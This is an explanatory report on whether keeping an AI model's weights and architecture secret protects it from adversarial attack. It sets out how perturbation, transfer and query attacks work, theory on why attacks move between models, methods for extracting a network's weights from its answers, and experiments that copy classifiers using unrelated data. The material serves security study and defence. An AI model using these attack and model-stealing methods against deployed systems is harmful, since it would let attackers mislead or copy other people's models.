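# Does keeping an AI model's weights and architecture secret protect it from adversarial attack?

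## What is kept secret, and from whom

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit a large body of examples. California's law on large AI developers, SB 53 (2025), as the AGORA archive reproduces it, similarly defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. The architecture specifies the model's layers, their sizes and how they connect. Anyone who has both the weights and the architecture can run the model, copy it and study it for as long as they like.

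Many developers publish neither their models' weights nor their architecture. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly scoring of AI companies by university researchers, covered 13 developers, eight of which keep their weights closed. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about the model, which includes its size and architecture. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives two reasons to secure weights, which are to prevent misuse of the model and to protect intellectual property. The claim that secrecy also protects a model from adversarial attack is a separate one. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a model's inputs, training data or weights that makes it give wrong or harmful outputs.

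### What an attacker does with the weights

Suppose a simple model detects stop signs in pictures. Each picture has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. The model multiplies each brightness by that pixel's weight, adds up the results and outputs "stop sign" if the total is above zero. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the total for one photograph is 1.5.

An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.02 and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. A person would hardly notice the difference. Each change lowers the total by only 0.0002, but 10,000 of them lower it by 2, to −0.5, and the model no longer reports a stop sign. Equally small changes made at random mostly cancel, so they typically move the total by only about 0.02, a hundredth as far.

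The gradient is a list of how fast the output changes with each input number. In this one-layer model, it is the list of weights. A modern network has many layers, so its gradient differs from one input to the next, but anyone with the weights and the architecture can compute it with little more computation than it takes to run the model.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, defines adversarial examples as inputs designed to force a wrong output. In the usual formal version, an altered input x′ counts if its distance from a natural input x is at most some small ε and the model gets x′ wrong. For the stop sign, the distance is the largest change to any one pixel, and ε is 0.02. Requiring a small change is a convention that suits images. An attacker can change a malicious program by any amount, as long as it still does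 its damage and the filter lets it through.

### Levels of knowledge

The target is the model under attack. A surrogate is a model the attacker owns and uses in place of the target to prepare an attack.

| What the attacker has | Usual name | How the attacker looks for a harmful input |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and architecture | White-box attack | Computes the gradient and follows it |
| Architecture without the weights | Gray-box attack | Trains a surrogate of the same design and attacks that |
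| Queries only | Query attack | Sends inputs, watches the outputs and adjusts |
| Neither access nor queries | No-box attack | Prepares the input on a surrogate and sends it blind |

Sources use these names differently. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "black-box" both for attackers who can query the model and for attackers who have no access to it, and "gray-box" for a range of partial knowledge.

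Attackers can make up for much of what they don't know about a model by querying it. Against the stop-sign model, an attacker who sees the total can brighten one pixel at a time and note whether the total rises. After about 10,000 queries, the attacker knows the sign of every weight. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, and report that the earliest query attacks on neural networks estimated gradients this way. Later work concentrates on using fewer queries. An operator can reveal less by returning only a label instead of a score for every class, and can also cap queries or charge for them. But queries are not always limited when the weights are secret. Suya and colleagues point to models that run inside an encrypted enclave on the attacker's own hardware, where the weights stay hidden but the attacker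 can query as often as the hardware allows.

Some attackers cannot query the target model, such as a malware author who cannot try out the victim's filter beforehand. *Adversarial Example Games* (2020) formally defines this case as one in which the target might be any member of a family of plausible models, so the attacker needs inputs that work against the entire family.

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, object to the phrase "zero knowledge" because even this attacker knows what task the model performs, and so roughly what data trained it. For example, the attacker can infer that a network that tells animals apart was trained on pictures of animals.

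*SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024) orders these levels by ranking one source of information above another if the second can be computed efficiently from the first. Weights therefore rank above scores, since anyone with the weights can compute any score, and scores rank above labels. An architecture without weights yields no answers, so it does not rank above queries, and the two middle rows of the table are better read as different positions than as successive levels. In the paper's comparison of published attacks on image classifiers, information about the model mattered most. Attackers without it could make up much of the difference if they knew the training data or the training process, because attacks prepared on one model often work on another.

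### Reading and writing

All of these attackers leave the model unchanged and design an input using what they learn from examining the model or its answers. An attacker with write access can change the weights instead, and may then need no special input.

Suppose an attacker can overwrite one weight in the stop-sign model, the one for a pixel of medium brightness (0.5). Changing that weight from 0.01 to −4 lowers the total by about 2, as much as all 10,000 pixel changes did together, and it does so for every picture in which that pixel is about as bright. The attacker doesn't need to know the other 9,999 weights. An attacker who replaces all the weights knows the new ones completely, whatever the developer had hidden before. Secrecy might still help in intermediate cases, such as when an attacker can flip only a few bits of memory and would like to know which ones do the most damage.

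The literature on attacks separates knowing a model from being able to change it, though public debate often merges the two. NIST lists "model control", meaning control of the model's parameters, among an attacker's capabilities and treats knowledge of the model under its own heading. Carlini and colleagues note that an unconstrained attacker could flip bits in the weights, but they place this outside the scope of defences against adversarial examples. Good results in tests of those defences are therefore no evidence that a model can withstand attackers who can change its weights. *SoK: Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its table of defences, which lists software that conceals a model as a defence against adversarial inputs and model theft, and model authorization as the defence against attacks on the weights.

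SB 53 names "access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" the weights separately when it defines a critical safety incident. It also requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights against modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". Keeping the weights secret from the public does not restrict internal parties. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* observes that training a large language model takes so many teams that many people end up with access to the weights. It recommends limiting that access to those who need it, for only as long as they need it.

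### Which secrets are worth keeping

Cryptographers settled a similar dispute long ago. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy captured it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later put it as "the enemy knows the system". Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace this history and ask what AI developers can learn from it. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers keep only the key, a short random number, secret and assume that everything else is public.

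Someone who wants to rely on secret weights could argue that the architecture is the system and the weights are the key. Carlini and colleagues give two requirements for a legitimate secret, which can be used to test this comparison. The defender must be able to generate a new secret efficiently after a leak, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract any information about the secret.

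A cryptographic key is a suitable secret for a system's security to depend on, because its owner can generate another in a fraction of a second and cipher designers aim for systems in which no feasible number of queries reveals the key.

Weights are hard to replace, and a model's outputs reveal information about them. To replace them, a developer must train the model again at great expense, and the new model is likely to share many of the old one's mistakes. Every output is calculated from the weights and so carries some information about them. In the stop-sign model, an attacker can learn the sign of every weight with 10,000 queries. A large network is much harder to recover exactly, but Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, points out that an attacker can train a substitute on the target's answers and use it to search for harmful inputs.

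An architecture is an even weaker secret. Its description is short, many employees know it, and a leaked weights file usually shows the size of each layer. An attacker who doesn't know the exact design can try several likely ones, which is why Fenaux and Kerschbaum give "a set of possible architectures" its own place in their ordering. Changing the architecture after a leak also requires retraining the model.

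Some machine learning defences keep the right kind of secret. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, hide only a key. They assume that the attacker knows the architecture and the training data and can see the classifier's output for any input. According to Carlini and colleagues, randomness the defender draws afresh for each input is also the right kind of secret, but a fixed random vector added to every output is not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

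*ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) tests a defence against attackers who train models on data from a chip's power use. The defence perturbs this data by a fixed, public rule. When the attacker applied the same rule to the training data and retrained, the accuracy of one attack model rose from 45.5% to 56.5% with the defence at its strongest setting. The paper therefore classes the fixed rule as obfuscation and suggests using a new secret pattern for each run.

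### The case for secrecy, and the case against relying on it

Secrecy can be useful even if it fails a cryptographer's test. Hall and colleagues, who are critics of obscurity, concede that in a technical sense hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, since attackers first have to find out how it works. Pavlovic (2011) goes further in *Gaming security by obscurity*, asking whether a defender can gain security by exploiting the limits of an attacker's ingenuity. Modern cryptography assumes that attackers will find any attack that exists, but real attackers have limited ingenuity as well as limited computing power.

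In practice, secrecy mostly makes attacks take more time and resources. Hiding the weights deprives attackers of the exact gradient, which in the stop-sign example made a factor-of-100 difference to those who had neither queries nor a surrogate. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, had full access to deployed systems with millions of users, and found that attackers seldom succeed at the first attempt even when they know every parameter. They suggest that a system should stop answering after several suspicious inputs. Such a lockout works much better when the weights are secret, because an attacker who has them can test inputs offline and submit only one that already works. I think the best practical argument for secrecy is that it makes other defences more useful.

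There is less evidence from real attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on systems that detect network intrusions, notes that outsiders have neither the gradients of a deployed detector nor a way to query it. It cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence that a real intruder had ever used gradients to evade a detector. This gives some support for secrecy, though an intruder who succeeded would have little reason to publish the method. The paper also reports an argument that the most practical attacks are blind changes that need no knowledge of the model and no queries, and secrecy does not prevent such attacks.

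Hall and colleagues object to relying on obscurity as the main protection, but not to using it as one measure among many. A developer who counts on nobody knowing the design may leave faults in it, and fewer outsiders can find and report them. Those faults exist even if nobody has published an attack. Papernot adds that secrecy may end, because an insider can leak the model or someone with a device that contains it can reverse-engineer the software.

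Gradient masking is a small version of this problem. It leaves the weights in place but makes the gradients useless to an attacker. Papernot describes how attackers get around it by preparing their inputs on another model whose gradients are intact. The harmful inputs still exist, and the defence only makes them harder to find using the model's own gradients. This is why Carlini and colleagues want defences tested against attackers who know everything. A model that withstands such an attacker also withstands one who knows less, but the reverse isn't necessarily true.

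Unlike cryptography, machine learning does not yet have a full replacement for secrecy. NIST notes that the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs, so most defences are trusted because they seem to work. Secrecy that only makes attacks harder is therefore worth more for these models than it would be for a sound cipher.

Evidence is needed to establish how much harder secrecy makes an attack, and for how long. Theory can explain why an attack built on one model should work on another, but under assumptions that real models may not meet. Laboratory experiments with surrogate models can show how little an attacker needs to know, and running the same attack with and without knowledge of the target measures how much protection secrecy adds, though usually on models smaller than commercial ones. Tests on commercial systems avoid that limitation, but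 outsiders cannot see which defences were running behind the interface. Records of leaks omit thefts that nobody noticed. To study attacks that change a model's weights, experimenters have to alter the weights of a running model. The alternative to secrecy is to limit how much any one data supplier, employee or machine can change. Such a limit can come with a proof, which holds only while the number of hostile parties stays within the limit it assumes.

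## Theory: why an attack built on one model works on another

In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares an input on a surrogate model and then uses it on the target. The attack can succeed only if an input that fools the surrogate also fools the target, even though their weights differ. A short calculation shows when this happens and how much weaker the attack is without the target's own weights.

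### The angle between two gradients

A model's loss on an input is a number that grows as the output gets further from the correct answer. An attacker tries to raise the target's loss until the output is wrong. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, begin with the standard approximation for a small change δ to the input:

new loss ≈ old loss + δ · g

Here g is the gradient of the target's loss. To compute δ · g, multiply the change in each input number by its entry in the gradient and add up the results. For a change of fixed length ε (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), this sum is largest when δ points in the same direction as g. A white-box attacker can therefore raise the loss by about ε‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. An attacker who has only a surrogate takes the same step along the surrogate's gradient instead,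 and the result is:

rise in the target's loss ≈ ε × ‖g‖ × cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two gradients. Its cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the cosine is negative, the step improves the target's answer. Under this approximation, the only protection from hiding the weights is that the attacker must take a step 1/cos θ times as long.

In the stop-sign model, a white-box attacker brings the photograph's total from 1.5 to zero by changing each of the 10,000 pixels by 0.015. Suppose another attacker uses a surrogate whose weights are the same size but have the right sign for 6,250 pixels and the wrong sign for 3,750, giving a cosine of 0.25. The helpful changes outnumber the harmful ones by only 2,500, so this attacker must change each pixel by 0.06, four times as much. Someone who guesses the signs at random typically gets a cosine of about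 0.01 and would need to change each pixel by 1.5, more than the whole range from black to white.

Random guesses at an attack direction get worse as inputs get larger. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, use the fact that the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one in n dimensions has mean zero and variance 1/n. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 numbers per image, so a random direction has a typical cosine of about 0.018. If the surrogate's direction has a cosine of 0.25 with the target's, an angle of 76 degrees, it is about 14 times as useful as a random guess.

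The formula also contains the length of the target's gradient, which a developer can reduce whether or not the weights are public. A target with a long gradient is easy to attack with any surrogate that is even roughly aligned. Demontis and colleagues found that stronger regularization, a training penalty that favours simpler models, shortened the gradient and made models of the same type harder to fool.

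They tested the formula on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s. Each target learned from 5,900 images and each surrogate from a different 5,900, and the attacker sent no queries. Surrogate-target pairs with better-aligned gradients had a higher ratio of transfer-attack errors to white-box-attack errors, as the formula predicts. However, the models were small, and the neural networks among them had only two hidden layers of 50 units each.

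### Where the approximation breaks down

The formula assumes that the loss has a constant slope. In a deep network the slope changes as the input moves, so the formula becomes less reliable for longer steps. A loss is called β-smooth if moving the input by a distance d changes the gradient by at most βd. The true rise in a β-smooth loss can fall short of the estimate by as much as βε²/2, so a rise is guaranteed only for steps shorter than 2‖g‖cos θ/β. At a cosine of 0.25, this limit is a quarter of what it is for a white-box attacker, but the step needed for the same estimated rise is four times as long. The factor of four is exact for the stop-sign model's total but only a rough guide for a deep network.

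The error can also favour the attacker. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so the formula implies that no surrogate can beat the target's own gradient, but Demontis and colleagues found surrogates that did, in experiments where the attacker altered training data instead of inputs. They explain that an attacker who follows the gradient of a jagged loss can get stuck at a local maximum, which a smoother surrogate avoids. Gradient masking is an extreme case of the same problem, because the formula wrongly predicts that a model with a flattened gradient is safe.

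Some models, such as random forests, have no useful gradient. A random forest classifies an input with many decision trees, each of which checks whether particular numbers in the input exceed set thresholds. Attacks that Demontis and colleagues prepared on other models still fooled random forests. One tree classified a digit as an 8 if a certain pixel was above 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

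### Why separately trained models are alike

Two models can have very different weights and still be vulnerable to exactly the same inputs. Gupta and colleagues prove this by constructing such a pair. They start with a network whose last layer takes a list of internal numbers as input, rotate that list as a vector, and adjust the last layer to undo the rotation. The new network has different weights but computes the same function, so any input that fools one also fools the other. But an attack built on the first network that changes the internal numbers directly has, on average, no more effect on the second than a change in a random direction.

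Separately trained models do not compute identical functions, but *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that they rely on the same patterns in the data. In the paper, a feature is any number computed from the input, and it is useful if it correlates with the correct label. Some useful features are robust, such as the shape of an ear. Others are too faint for people to notice, and a small change to the image can reverse them. Training rewards only accuracy, so a model learns both kinds. Two models trained on similar data are likely to learn many of the same faint features, and a change that reverses those features will fool both models.

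Their main experiment tests whether the faint features carry real information. They altered photographs from CIFAR-10 slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned each one to a wrong class, then relabelled each photograph with that class. In one version, every photograph from a given class got the same wrong label, so all the dogs might be labelled "cat". To a person, every label in this set is wrong. A new model that learned the visible shapes would call real dogs cats and score close to zero on ordinary photographs. The models trained on this set classified 43.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly, where guessing would give 10% and normal training gave 95.3%. In another version, where the wrong class was chosen at random, the score was 63.3%.

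To connect this to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled photographs. The architectures that learned most from them were also fooled most often by attacks prepared on the original classifier. Five architectures is a small sample, and the researchers don't claim that faint features explain every adversarial example. They cite Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that do not transfer and from which a new model learns nothing useful. Shared features are therefore a better explanation of why attacks transfer than of why adversarial examples exist.

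A smooth loss also helps the gradients of different models align. If a model's loss changes sharply from point to point, retraining it on a fresh sample of the same data can move the peaks and valleys, and an attack that depends on one of them fails on other models. Demontis and colleagues found that simpler, more strongly regularized surrogates had steadier gradients, and in attacks that alter inputs, these were on average closer to the targets' gradients. An attacker can therefore do better with a simple surrogate than with one as complex as the target.

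### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

A more recent explanation is superposition, meaning that a network often represents more features than it has internal numbers to store them in. For example, ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 numbers. Features must therefore share directions, so activating one slightly activates others. This interference is small on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once. An attacker can change many features slightly at the same time, in directions whose effects add up against the correct answer.

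Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, calculated the best attack on small artificial networks from the arrangement of their features. They then ran a standard gradient attack that did not use this calculation. The input changes produced by the two methods had a cosine similarity of 0.97 in the smallest network and 0.92 in the largest. In these artificial settings, the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98% as the models' feature arrangements became more alike. Correlations in the training data help determine the arrangement, so models trained on similar data tend to have similar arrangements. This fits well with the account of shared features and adds a description of where those features are in the network. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*,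 suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy models, they found that increasing superposition also increased vulnerability. They had no way to test this in a real network, and they acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on the mechanism.

Adversarial training, a defence in which a developer trains a model on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them, can make models more alike. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks prepared on models trained this way transfer more readily. These models rely more on the meaningful parts of an image, which other models also use, while ordinary models often depend on small local details that other models don't use. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares which parts of an input different classifiers are sensitive to. The similarity was near zero for pairs that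 included an ordinary classifier and consistently positive for pairs of adversarially trained ones, even with different architectures. Attacks also transferred more readily between adversarially trained classifiers than in pairs that included an ordinary one.

The near-zero transfer figure for ordinary pairs is hard to reconcile with the idea that all models share faint features. Differences in architecture may partly explain it, since *Defense That Attacks* found strong transfer between ordinary models from the same family, such as a small and a large DenseNet. The more practical concern for a developer who keeps a defended model secret is that an attacker can apply the same published defence to a surrogate.

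### Bounds on transfer

The first-order formula estimates how far the loss rises on one input. *TRS* (2021) instead proves upper and lower limits on the probability that an attack transfers. Its authors count an attack as transferring if both models classify the original input correctly and both give the attacker's chosen label for the altered one. If both models are β-smooth and neither has a gradient longer than B, the probability is at most

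(ξ₁ + ξ₂) / (L − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²)

provided that the denominator is positive. ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the models' average losses on ordinary inputs. L is the lowest loss that either model assigns to the attacker's chosen label before the attack. S is the highest cosine between the two models' gradients at any input.

Suppose each average loss is 0.05, L is 5, εB is 2.4 and βε² is 0.1. The bound is 100%, which excludes no outcome, if the two models' gradients coincide somewhere (S = 1). It falls to about 12% if the gradients are at right angles everywhere (S = 0). With a much smaller step, the bound is low for both pairs of models. With a slightly larger one, it fails altogether for the pair whose gradients coincide.

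The lower bound on transfer has the form C − k√(1 − S′), where S′ is the lowest cosine between the two models' gradients at any input, and C and k depend on the two models separately. The theorem therefore guarantees more transfer when the gradients are more similar. Smoothness tightens both the lower and upper bounds, making transfer more certain between models with similar gradients and less likely between models whose gradients are at right angles.

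An attack can transfer between two models even when their gradients are at right angles. If the models' decision boundaries are jagged, they can run side by side while the gradients point in different directions almost everywhere, so a step across one boundary usually crosses the other. The *TRS* experiments show this in ensembles, which are groups of models that give a joint answer. An ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 only to have dissimilar gradients classified none of the images correctly under a standard white-box attack. An ensemble trained for smoothness as well classified 50.5% correctly under the same attack.

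These bounds help explain transfer, but they are of limited use in judging whether a particular secret model is safe. S is the highest cosine between the two models' gradients over all possible inputs, so it can be close to 1 even if the gradients rarely agree. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) splits the upper bound into separate terms for the smoothness and gradient size of each model. The defender controls only the target's terms, because the attacker chooses the surrogate.

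Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, consider an attacker with a set of surrogates. Their bound on the attack's failure has three parts: how badly the attack does on the surrogates, how sharply the loss changes around the altered input, and how much the surrogates differ from the possible targets. The attacker can measure the first two without access to the target. Secrecy keeps the attacker from measuring the third, which depends on the target, but a more varied set of surrogates may reduce it.

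### Predicting success on one target

All of these results concern averages or worst cases. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, ask whether an attacker can predict if a particular input will fool a particular target. Their example is a fugitive who alters their face to get past an airport's recognition system and will not accept even a 20% chance of detection.

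Researchers tested the case where an attacker knows nearly everything about the target except its weights. They trained 102 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture, training data and algorithm, varying only the random starting weights. Two of the networks served as surrogates and 100 as targets. The researchers prepared 10,000 altered images on each surrogate, using matching settings so that they could compare the images in pairs. The results of a pair agreed 80% of the time, but mostly because neither image fooled any target. Among pairs in which at least one image fooled at least one target, the results agreed only 27% of the time. An attacker who tests an image on a copy of the target they trained themselves therefore learns little about whether it will work on the real one.

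Katzir and Elovici conclude that transfer is of little use to an attacker who must not fail. Their method probably overstates how hard transfer is, because it produces images that lie just across the surrogate's decision boundary, where a slight difference between models changes the outcome. Demontis and colleagues recommend going as far past the boundary as the permitted change allows, because inputs that a surrogate misclassifies with high confidence transfer better.

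The conclusion also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the average success rate was 36%. If each attempt had that chance independently, an attacker would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A spammer can easily make ten attempts, but a fugitive at an airport may get only one. Secrecy therefore protects much better against the fugitive, and a lockout after failed attempts limits more attackers in the same way.

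### What queries can reveal

The weights and architecture also have to stay secret from an attacker who queries the model. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units is piecewise linear, meaning its output follows a straight slope until a unit switches on or off, and then bends.

Suppose a network has one input x and one unit, and its output is 3 × max(0, 2x − 1). The output is zero until x reaches 0.5 and then rises by 6 for each unit of x. An attacker who queries x = 0.6 and x = 0.7 sees 0.6 and 1.2, works out the slope and traces the line back to the bend at 0.5. The attacker can't tell whether the original network was 3 × max(0, 2x − 1) or 6 × max(0, x − 0.5), but this makes no difference because both give the same output for every input.

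When a network has many inputs, the gradients on the two sides of a bend differ by a multiple of the weights that feed the unit causing it. In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov turned this into a practical attack in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. The attack searches for bends along lines between inputs, uses them to recover the first layer, and then recovers the later layers the same way. It produced a nearly exact copy of a handwriting classifier with 100,000 weights in less than an hour, using about 3 million queries.

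The bends do not show on which side each unit is active. In deeper layers, the 2020 attack worked this out by trying combinations. The number of combinations doubles with every unit in the layer, so a layer of 256 units would take 2²⁵⁶ trials. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez et al., 2024) describes a method that avoids this search, and its computing time grows only as a power of the network's size. In a demonstration on a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million weights, the method took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer.

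*Navigating the Deep*, a 2025 paper, points out that the faster method in that demonstration assumes the attacker has already recovered each unit's weights except for their sign, and that the 2020 technique for doing so rarely got beyond the third layer. The paper improves the technique enough to reach all eight layers of a CIFAR-10 network, with a close but imperfect match.

These attacks need exact numerical outputs, but in a 2025 paper on the "hard-label setting", Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues showed that an attacker can recover a network's weights even when the operator returns only labels. The boundary between two labels in a ReLU network consists of flat pieces that meet where a unit switches on or off, and an attacker can locate the boundary by testing points on either side. The researchers recovered nearly a million weights from a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 units in four hidden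 layers.

Returning only labels instead of scores increases the number of queries an attacker needs to learn a model's weights. A choice among ten labels carries at most 3.3 bits of information. If a million weights hold 32 independent bits each, learning them all takes at least about 10 million label queries, whatever the method. With ten scores of 32 bits each, 100,000 queries could in principle be enough.

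A language model with 100 billion weights is about 80,000 times as large as the biggest of these networks. Most such models also use smooth units, which have no sharp bends to find, and services usually return only rounded numbers or text. No one has published a full recovery of such a model from its answers, although researchers have recovered the last layer of a commercial model by a different method. But an attacker who only wants to fool a model doesn't need to recover it and can use a roughly aligned surrogate instead.

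### What theory leaves open

Theory does not predict what share of attacks would succeed on a large deployed model. The first-order formula requires the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's, and outsiders cannot compute a secret model's gradient directly. A developer could measure this cosine for one surrogate, but would not know which surrogate an attacker might build.

Text is a further difficulty, because an attacker cannot change a word by an arbitrarily small amount. Gupta and colleagues tested text attacks on models that accept both pictures and words, and found that the same attack could succeed every time on one model and never on another. Deployed services may also filter the model's inputs and outputs, but the bounds describe only the model itself.

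## Experiments with surrogates trained on unrelated data

A developer who hides a model's weights often hides its training data too. If attackers needed similar data to build a useful surrogate, hiding the data would itself be a strong defence. Researchers have tested whether attackers need similar data by using out-of-domain surrogates, which are trained on a different kind of data from the target's. For example, the surrogate might be trained on photographs of animals and furniture when the target classifies traffic signs.

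### Three ways to measure a surrogate

In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) made 180 copies of each of three image classifiers under different conditions. They distinguish three measures of a copy. Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the copy labels correctly. Fidelity is the share that it labels the same way as the target, the original classifier, whether or not the label is correct. Transferability is the share of adversarial inputs prepared on the copy that also fool the target.

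Suppose a target and a surrogate each label 90 out of 100 test pictures correctly. If they make the same ten mistakes, fidelity is 100%. If they make their mistakes on different pictures, fidelity is 80%, although accuracy hasn't changed. Neither number measures how the two models respond to deliberately altered pictures.

One of the copies in *Attackers Can Do Better* labelled 96.7% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with 93.6% for the target. It gave the same answer as the target on 98% of the pictures the target got right, but on only 21% of those the target got wrong. This copy would suit someone who wants to sell a rival service, but it reveals much less about the target's mistakes.

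Oliynyk and colleagues also prepared adversarial inputs on some of their copies, and between 0% and 16% of those inputs fooled the target. They suspect that their attack method made changes too small to transfer, a weakness that probably also affected Katzir and Elovici's experiment. The result shows that good accuracy and fidelity don't guarantee transfer, but the copies might still have been useful with a different attack method.

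A surrogate can also help an attacker even if it is poor at the task. *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on defending against model theft, notes that surrogates built to prepare adversarial inputs are much less accurate than other copies. Attackers who build these surrogates want to find the target's decision boundaries and don't need a model that works well on ordinary inputs.

### Copying with unrelated photographs

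*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) describes the best-known method of copying a model with unrelated data. The attacker doesn't know the target's architecture, its training data or what its output classes mean. The attacker sends the target many public photographs, records the probabilities it returns for each, and trains a network to return the same probabilities.

Suppose the target identifies bird species and the attacker sends a picture of a teapot. An answer of "40% finch, 30% grebe" reveals something about how the target turns shapes and colours into scores, even though it doesn't describe the teapot. After training on enough of these answers, the attacker's network begins to give the same answers as the target for birds too. Orekondy and colleagues report that a reasonable copy of an image-analysis service could cost as little as $30.

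In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), Atli, Szyller and colleagues repeated the attack on five targets. They sent each one 100,000 photographs from ImageNet, which covers 1,000 classes of objects and animals.

| What the target classifies | Share of its labels also in ImageNet | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, 256 classes | 42% | 74.6% | 72.2% | 97% |
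| Bird species, 200 classes | 1% | 77.2% | 70.9% | 92% |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10), 10 classes | None | 94.6% | 88.2% | 93% |
| Traffic signs, 43 classes | None | 98.1% | 94.8% | 97% |
| Eye disease in retina scans, 5 classes | None | 71.1% | 53.5% | 75% |

CIFAR-10 is more closely related to ImageNet than the table suggests, because both contain many animals and vehicles under different names. Traffic signs and retina scans are better tests. The surrogate nearly matched the target's accuracy on traffic signs but reached only three quarters of it on retina scans.

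The attacker's photographs also need to be varied. When Atli and colleagues queried the other four targets with retina scans, the copies' accuracy fell to between 3.9% and 41.9%. Even ImageNet covered the classes unevenly. The CIFAR-10 target labelled few of the ImageNet photographs "horse", and the copy labelled only 79% of horse images correctly, compared with the target's 96%.

Much of the success in the table also seems to depend on a shared starting point. The targets and copies were all pretrained networks that the researchers adapted to the task. When they trained small targets from scratch, the copies recovered only about 60% of the target's accuracy on traffic signs and 73% on CIFAR-10. Using a different pretrained architecture for the copy changed these figures by only a few points. Pretraining the copy but not the target may matter less if the attacker has better data. Oliynyk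 and colleagues used CIFAR-10's own training images to turn a pretrained network into a copy with 92% fidelity, even though the target had been trained from scratch.

The surrogate also recovers less of the target's accuracy when the target returns only its top label, though the effect varies by classifier. In a separate comparison by Atli and colleagues, the share recovered fell from 71% to 23% for the bird classifier and from 94% to 93% for the traffic-sign classifier. They attribute the difference mainly to the number of classes, because a single label leaves out more information when there are 200 species.

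An attacker who gets only labels can compensate by making more queries. In *Copycat CNN*, Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018) had target networks label about 3.4 million unrelated photographs, then trained copies on those labels. They reasoned that if a network gives a definite wrong answer to a slightly altered image, it will also give definite answers to images unrelated to its task. They copied classifiers for facial expressions, everyday objects and pedestrian crossings in satellite images. Every copy reached at least 93.7% of its target's performance, and at least 98.6% after further training on some relevant images labelled by the target. However, the copies had the same architecture as their targets, which a real attacker might not know.

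In the CIFAR-10 part of this experiment, the copy trained on unrelated pictures reached 94% accuracy, while the copy trained on relevant ones reached 90%. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that the comparison was uneven, since the attacker used 3.4 million unrelated pictures and only 269,000 relevant ones. The larger quantity more than made up for the lack of relevance.

Knockoff Nets remains a common test attack, and *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses it as one of its two attacks. But these experiments mostly measure how well the copy performs the target's task. Oliynyk and colleagues left transferability out of their comparison of published model-stealing attacks because papers measure it with different methods and perturbation sizes. The evidence that unrelated data is enough to copy a model is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the copy is useful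 for preparing adversarial attacks.

### Copying with generated inputs

In data-free extraction, the attacker has no photographs and instead trains a second network, called a generator, to produce inputs. Attackers often train it to produce inputs on which the copy and the target disagree. The attacker uses the target's answers to correct the copy, then trains the generator to find new disagreements, and repeats both steps.

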